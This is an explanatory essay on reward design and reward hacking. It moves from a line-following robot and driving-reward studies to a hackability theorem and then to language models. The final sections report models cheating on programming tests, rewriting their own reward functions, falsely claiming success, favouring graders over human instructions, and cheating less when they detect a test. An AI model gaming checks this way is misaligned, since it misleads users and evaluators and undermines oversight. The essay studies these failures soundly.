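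The reward's main benefit was that it worked with large batches, which let the team train on 300 million steps in a week. The resulting system scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings and 62 for a system trained to imitate a hand-written planner. The planner itself scored 73, but it had information about upcoming hazards that the others lacked. The 42-point lead over Roach therefore came from more data and other changes as well as a better reward.

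In a second simulator, nuPlan, every scene lasts 15 seconds. Cars that finished their route early could earn no more reward, and they drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. The team added a bonus for each moment the car survived, worth 60 of the 100 points. A car that stood still for the whole scene without a collision would collect all 60. An alternative reward that added its terms together scored higher in nuPlan, where cars start at a human driver's speed and can't easily avoid driving. In the first simulator, preliminary runs with this kind of reward did worse because the cars could learn to stand still.

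A line follower could use the same formula, with 100 points per lap and a factor for centring, but the designer would have to apply the factor only to gains. Otherwise, a robot could drive 10 centimetres forward in the centre for 10 points, then reverse 10 centimetres near the edge of the tape, where a factor of 0.5 would halve its loss to 5. It would gain 5 points per round trip and end where it started. The reward also depends on knowing the car's exact position, which a simulator provides directly. Jaeger and colleagues have not tested their system on a real car.

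### Separate objectives and several designers

In a 2018 article, Vamplew and his colleagues proposed giving each aspect of a task its own reward instead of adding everything into one number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this idea as a vector reward, which means that after each step the robot receives a list of numbers, one for each objective.

The robot then needs a rule for choosing between policies that do well on different objectives. One option is a threshold. For a line follower, the first objective might be to spend at least 80% of steps on the line, and the second to gain distance along the path. All policies that meet the threshold count as equally good on the first objective, so the robot chooses among them by distance. In the earlier example, the robot was on the line 100% of the time when it drove back and forth, 90% when it drove laps and 30% when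 it drove straight ahead. Driving straight ahead fails the threshold, and laps gain more distance than driving back and forth, so the robot chooses laps.

Any threshold above 30% and up to 90% would work here, and a designer can understand a threshold more easily than the size of a forward bonus. But a threshold of 95% would rule out the lap policy and leave only driving back and forth. Vamplew and colleagues have also found that learners with a safety threshold sometimes stop taking useful actions when the risk of breaching it becomes too high. A line follower might do this just before a curve. The method also can't make up for a missing measurement, because a robot that senses only the line has no second objective to consider.

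The 2018 proposal also dealt with mistakes in the rewards. Several people would write rewards independently, and the system would discard the extreme ones. Suppose five designers each score policies out of 10. All five give laps 9. One forgets about distance and gives driving back and forth 10, while the other four give it 0. If the system drops the highest and lowest score for each policy and averages the rest, driving back and forth gets 0 and laps get 9, so the mistake has no effect.

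This method can fail if most of the designers omit the same thing. If four of the five forget about distance, dropping the extremes removes the only score of 0, and driving back and forth wins by 10 to 9. A plain average would have given it 8, because it would have included the score from the one designer who noticed the problem.

The chance that several designers make the same mistake depends heavily on whether their mistakes are independent. If each designer had a 30% chance of forgetting distance, independently of the others, four or more would forget it only 3% of the time. If working with the same floor sensor made them all forget it together, the chance would stay at 30%.

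### What mistakes do experts make?

Published rewards suggest that experts tend to make the same mistakes. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in depth, and developed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a flaw, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Question for a line follower |
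|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the robot earn reward for a means, such as the forward command? |
| Preference order | Does a clean lap earn more than behaviour that everyone considers worse? |
| Risk tolerance | How often can the robot lose the line before parking becomes the better choice? |
| Learnable loopholes | If a trained robot does something odd, does the reward encourage it? |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out distance or anything else that matters? |
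| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same error twice? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until one particular robot behaved? |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the discount factor, the step length and the rule for ending attempts? |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre or never changing lanes. The researchers studied ten papers in depth, including eight of these thirteen. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe under the potential-based theorem. The researchers acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement.

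The preference check is more objective and compares a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with one that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

The risk check extends this to chances of success. Suppose a line follower earns 10 for a full lap, 0 for staying parked, and −5 for losing the line halfway (5 for the half lap minus a penalty of 10). A robot that completes a third of its laps and loses the line halfway on the rest averages (1/3) × 10 − (2/3) × 5 = 0, the same as parking. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the robot loses the line on almost two laps in three. For driving to score higher only when the robot completes more than nine laps in ten, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 95. Even under the most cautious reward for the cars, driving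 would have scored higher than parking for a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

A low penalty is useful early in training, though. With a penalty of 95, a robot that completes only one lap in ten would lose an average of 80 points per attempt and would learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

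They found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already removed them. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error may catch obvious problems, but it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of tests.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how well this method works. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for an agent on a small grid. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only in one corner and only when it isn't thirsty, so it has to keep returning to another corner for water. The reward has just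 four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from the task. This can happen if an agent gets at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for having eaten. Its best policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking, much as the Lego robot kept collecting reward on its straight. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to judge how good each action was in each situation, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Vamplew's reward looks correct when each step is judged separately, since being on the path is always good, and fails only when the robot adds up the rewards.

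This is the closest figure here to a failure rate for a known number of attempts. The sample is small, so the figure could easily be 15 points too high or too low, and the test used a grid rather than a robot. But the task was simple and the participants were experts, so beginners with real robots are unlikely to do much better.

The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards, which worked well with their chosen algorithm or settings but less well with others. Separate computer experiments drew on 5,196 rewards for the same grid. When the researchers changed the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards was largely unrelated to the old one. Someone who borrows a working reward for a line follower should therefore retest it with their own robot and settings.

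### Rewards learned from people or written by language models

A designer can also have a program infer the reward. Some methods infer a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, while others fit one to a person's judgements of which of two runs is better. With either approach, the designer still has to measure the right things. Knox and colleagues note that these methods have traditionally learned only the weights of attributes the designer has already chosen. If those attributes are centring and steering, no choice of weights can reward distance. Neural networks can learn a reward without such a list, but they still depend on their data. A person comparing five-second clips of a robot on a straight couldn't tell laps from shuttling, so the clips would have to be long enough to include a curve.

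Muslimani and colleagues warn that their score for comparing a reward with a person's ranking can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot considers which other objectives could have led to the same reward and acts cautiously. This could help a line follower that meets its first crossing after training on a plain oval. It would have helped Vamplew's robot less, because his reward failed on the track he designed it for.

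Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write rewards. In Eureka, an early example from that year, a model wrote rewards as code, a simulator trained policies on them, and the model revised the code based on the results. *ROOT* (2026) cites later methods that add human feedback or search through a tree of possible rewards. Automation lets a designer try many more rewards, but choosing among them still requires a test score. If a line follower's score is time spent on the line, the program will keep rewards that produce shuttling and may find them faster than a person would. Scoring completed laps instead would rule out those rewards.

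Programs that search for rewards usually choose the best one and keep it while adjusting the other settings, but Booth and colleagues' results suggest that a reward that did best under the old settings may do badly under the new ones.

### Testing before and after training

Before training, the designer should write down the intended behaviour and then list cheap ways of earning reward without it. For a line follower, the list should include:

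- standing still or turning left and right on the spot
- reversing along a straight, or turning round and driving back
- driving across the bare floor or circling over the markers
- pushing against an obstacle while the wheels slip
- driving as slowly as possible
- leaving the line at once to end the attempt

The next step is to calculate each policy's return, using the same discount factor as the learner. For the turning robot in the first table, with coloured strips every 10 centimetres, signed counting and γ = 0.99, driving laps gains about 0.12 strips per step, for a return of about 12. A robot that keeps turning round to drive back and forth between two strips alternately gains 1 and loses 1. Its return is about 0.5, because discounting shrinks each loss slightly more than the gain before it. Standing still has a return of 0. If any unwanted policy's return comes close to 12, the designer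 should change the reward before training begins.

Calculations only cover policies that someone has thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, and considers it impractical to search by hand for every unintended incentive in a task as complex as driving. A line follower is simple enough to check by hand, but its designer still has to observe the behaviour it learns.

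During training, the designer should record completed laps separately from reward. A single light beam across the start line isn't enough, because the robot could trigger it repeatedly by moving back and forth. Three beams around the track, counted in order and with reversals subtracted, would work for the same reason as three colours of tape. A person could also count the laps by hand. If reward rises while laps stay flat, the robot has probably found a loophole. If both stay flat, it may just need more practice.

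The choice of test tracks also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks test situations likely to expose faults in a reward. The method outperformed picking situations at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one revealing case, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. For a line follower, a long plain straight may reveal more than a track with many bends, because it gives the robot room to shuttle back and forth. The designer should also start the robot at different places, run it in both directions and repeat the training several times. Even if 20 separately trained robots all complete their laps, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

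A reward that passes these tests may still be hackable in the strict sense that Skalse, Howe and colleagues define in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. When a test exposes a fault, Knox and colleagues advise changing the main reward only to measure the task better. If the robot is learning the right task but too slowly, the designer should adjust a separate shaping reward instead. After either change, the designer should recalculate the returns and test the robot on a track not used for the repair.

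## Do more capable learners make the problem better or worse?

Vamplew's Lego robot stored everything it had learned in a table of twelve numbers. A system with far more capacity and training can find strategies that such a table could not represent, but it may also be able to work out what its designer wants. Which of these matters more depends partly on what kind of problem the robot's failure illustrates, and people disagree about that.

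### An ordinary mistake or a general problem?

On one view, Vamplew made an ordinary design error. He left distance out of the reward, saw how the robot behaved and fixed the problem with one extra reward. Programmers leave requirements out of all kinds of software and find most of these mistakes by testing. People who compile lists of reward failures favour amusing cases, so the lists make the problem look bigger than it is. Even Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the best argument for the opposing view, wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice" with some care.

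More recent evidence can also support this view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in new settings, but in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training against this behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review concludes that models clearly can behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions.

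On the other view, the robot is a small example of what happens whenever a learner optimises a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Time on the line and travel along the path agree for the behaviour the designer has in mind, but they can differ for other behaviours, and a stronger learner explores more of the behaviours for which they differ.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that the forward bonus is 1 and the robot receives it only on the line. Laps then average a reward of 1.5 per step, while driving along a straight, turning round and driving back averages 1.52. Turning round takes eight turns in the same direction, which a robot choosing at random among three actions would produce about once in 3,300 tries. A weak learner would probably never find the turn and would settle on laps. A stronger one might find it, gain about 1% more reward and stop completing laps.

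The two views are partly about different things, since a gap between the reward and the task can exist in almost every case and still be easy to close in most. The main disagreement is over whether designers will keep noticing the gaps in time as learners improve.

### What Skalse and colleagues proved

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns of a policy π under the true reward and the written one. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

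J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a conflict.

The paper's main result applies to the set of all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It assumes a finite number of states, all of them reachable, a finite number of actions (at least two), and rewards that don't depend on earlier history. Under these assumptions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem allows both.

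Time on the line and completed laps show how a conflict arises. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy | Time on the line | Laps per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 100% | 1 |
| Back and forth | 100% | 0 |
| Straight ahead regardless of the line | 30% | 0 |
| Toss a coin at the start between perfect laps and straight ahead | 65% | 0.5 |

The two measures never conflict over the first three policies. Driving laps and driving back and forth give equal time on the line, while driving back and forth and driving straight ahead give the same number of laps. The coin toss creates a conflict because it produces more laps than driving back and forth but less time on the line. A robot that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result, so its policy isn't stationary. But a stationary policy of driving laps with occasional random actions causes the same conflict if the robot sometimes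 loses the line and still finishes some laps.

The first three rows also show that an unhackable pair may not be good enough, since time on the line still gives the same score to driving back and forth as to perfect laps.

The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum: the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counted for less. If these counts are coordinates, every policy is a point in space, and each reward makes the return rise steadily in one direction, like the height of a tilted plane. Unless two planes tilt in exactly the same direction, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. The set of all policies has room for such a move, so it contains a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

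The result still holds if a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost deterministically, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

The theorem doesn't imply that rewards conflict over every restricted set of policies. If the robot must follow a fixed rule with one action for each state, it has a finite number of policies, such as 3⁴ = 81 for four states and three actions. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to the first, isn't constant and doesn't give the same ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The counts for two policies always do, and two rewards that each prefer one of those policies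 can only agree or conflict.

Some omissions from a reward are harmless. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The theorem for finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists. That reward needn't be a simpler version of the true one, and a designer can't use the theorem to check whether the reward they wrote is unhackable.

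The result for all policies doesn't strictly cover Vamplew's robot. With only four sensor readings, the robot could use only a small subset of the policies available to a robot that could detect its position on the track. Some such subsets allow unhackable pairs of reward functions and others don't.

Skalse and colleagues also admit that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts conflicts over policies that no learner is likely to discover. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters how a dishwashing reward would rank that outcome.

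*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts with an existing policy, such as a hand-written line-following controller, and considers only written rewards that correlate with the true reward while that policy is running. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition so that a written reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the existing policy. A reward for time on the line is therefore hackable if the trained robot drives back and forth while the hand-written controller completes laps. A reward for signed distance is not hackable if its best policy completes at least as many laps as the controller, even if the reward ranks two clumsy policies in the wrong order.

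Neither definition predicts how often learners will find the conflicts, which only experiments can show.

### What happened when researchers enlarged the learner?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reported the first systematic experiments on this question in 2022. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and used them to train neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the task.

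| Simulation | True objective | Faulty rewards | Rewards that led to worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes with little acceleration | 4 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | Low health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | Points, with smooth movement | 2 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost of treatment | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five bad cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. One traffic reward used average speed in place of commuting time. Small networks controlling a car on a slip road let it merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, which earned a higher reward. Suppose that 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road all travel at 20 metres a second if the car merges. If it stops and the others speed up to 22, the average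 rises to almost 21, but the stopped driver never completes the commute.

The written and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases, even where the final behaviour was bad. A designer who checked the reward on a sample of early runs might therefore have found nothing wrong.

The type of fault seems to have mattered. Four rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to worse results. The other five used a different measure or monitored only part of the road network, and four of these led to worse results. Vamplew's original reward also used a different measure. With only nine rewards, this is weak evidence.

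The results are good evidence that greater capability can make a faulty reward worse, but they don't show how often it does, because the researchers wrote all nine rewards to be faulty. In two cases, whether the larger networks failed depends heavily on the true objective the researchers chose. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment. The larger COVID networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early, and did badly only on political cost.

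Greater capability was harmless in one Riverraid case. The reward encouraged the player to survive as long as possible and shoot as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better and shot less, but they survived so much longer that their scores rose. In the other Riverraid case, enlarging the network did no harm, but with longer training the true score rose at first and then fell.

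### Reward hacking by language models

The networks in those experiments could each do only one job. Current language models write software, run it and read the results, and developers train many of them with rewards for passing automatic tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that several recent models sometimes cheated on its programming and research tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, or in at least 30% of runs. On one task in the second set, it cheated in every run. METR attributes the difference mainly to o3 being able to see the complete scoring program for the second set, although those tasks were also harder. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and its program returned an answer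 that the scoring software had already calculated. When asked afterwards whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

METR also tried changing the instructions for one task, with 20 runs for each version (results reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

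A year later, cheating had become common enough to disrupt the measurement of capability itself. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

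| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the longest tasks without data. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

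Cheating can inflate the scores that researchers use to judge which models are more capable. This may be one reason why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a study that used impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Anthropic's Claude models were an exception to this trend.

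*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite. It gave programming agents a set of visible tests and then ran hidden tests on the finished software. Strong and weak models both passed almost all of the visible tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests, but the weak models' scores dropped much more. This measure doesn't distinguish a model that deliberately wrote code just to pass the visible tests from one that wrote fragile code, so part of the improvement may be better programming rather than less cheating.

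Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that most of them cheated more as the games got harder. If the same games are easier for a stronger model, it has less need to cheat, but its users may give it harder tasks. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks it can solve honestly about half the time.

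Training matters as well as general ability. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the December 2026 results, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Such large differences between strong models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, at least the kinds these tests detect.

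However, a model's measured cheating rate varies between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The Center for AI Safety's test, *CheatBench* (2026), plants opportunities to cheat in a wide range of work, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for the same model on that test. In a third group's unfinished benchmark, the rate was about 30%. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the test's designers planted.

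### What carries over from the robot?

Language models share the robot's problem, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not anyone wanted it. Sometimes this happens without the model reasoning about the designer or the scoring. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to give the model a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. As with the robot, the designers discovered the fault by noticing the odd behaviour.

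The advice to measure the task separately from the reward also carries over. *SpecBench*'s hidden tests serve the same purpose as counting a line follower's laps, since the visible tests alone barely distinguished good software from bad.

A language model differs from Vamplew's robot in what it knows about its designer's aims. The robot found its zig-zag by trial and error and had no representation of Vamplew or his aims, so it had no way to recognise that the zig-zag was wrong. A language model can often describe what the user wants and how the tests will score its work. According to Rogero, Thaman found that 72% of the cheating episodes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) included an explicit rationale. This knowledge could help a model follow its designer's intention even when the reward is faulty, which is the best reason to expect more capable learners to reduce the problem. But o3's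 ten answers of "no" show that a model can recognise the intention and still act against it.

Training on a faulty reward may even strengthen that tendency. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave versions of o3 beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model favoured the grader, and more strongly as training progressed.

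People can also give a language model instructions, whereas Vamplew could influence his robot only through its reward, sensors and actions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it.

Language models also carry habits from training into new work. The robot failed on the same track where it learned, but the models in METR's tests received no reward for their scores. METR takes their cheating as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. A fault carried over from earlier training is harder to trace, and it can reach ordinary users. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organisation, that checked real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight. Transluce judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

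Watching the learner is also less reliable. The robot would have zig-zagged the same way with nobody in the room, but a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment and a couple of days' work.

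If the effect is real, falling rates of cheating in tests could be partly due to models getting better at recognising tests. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less. In its 2025 report, METR also warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly. It suggested that a more robust approach might be to repair the scoring program each time, much as Vamplew changed his robot's reward.
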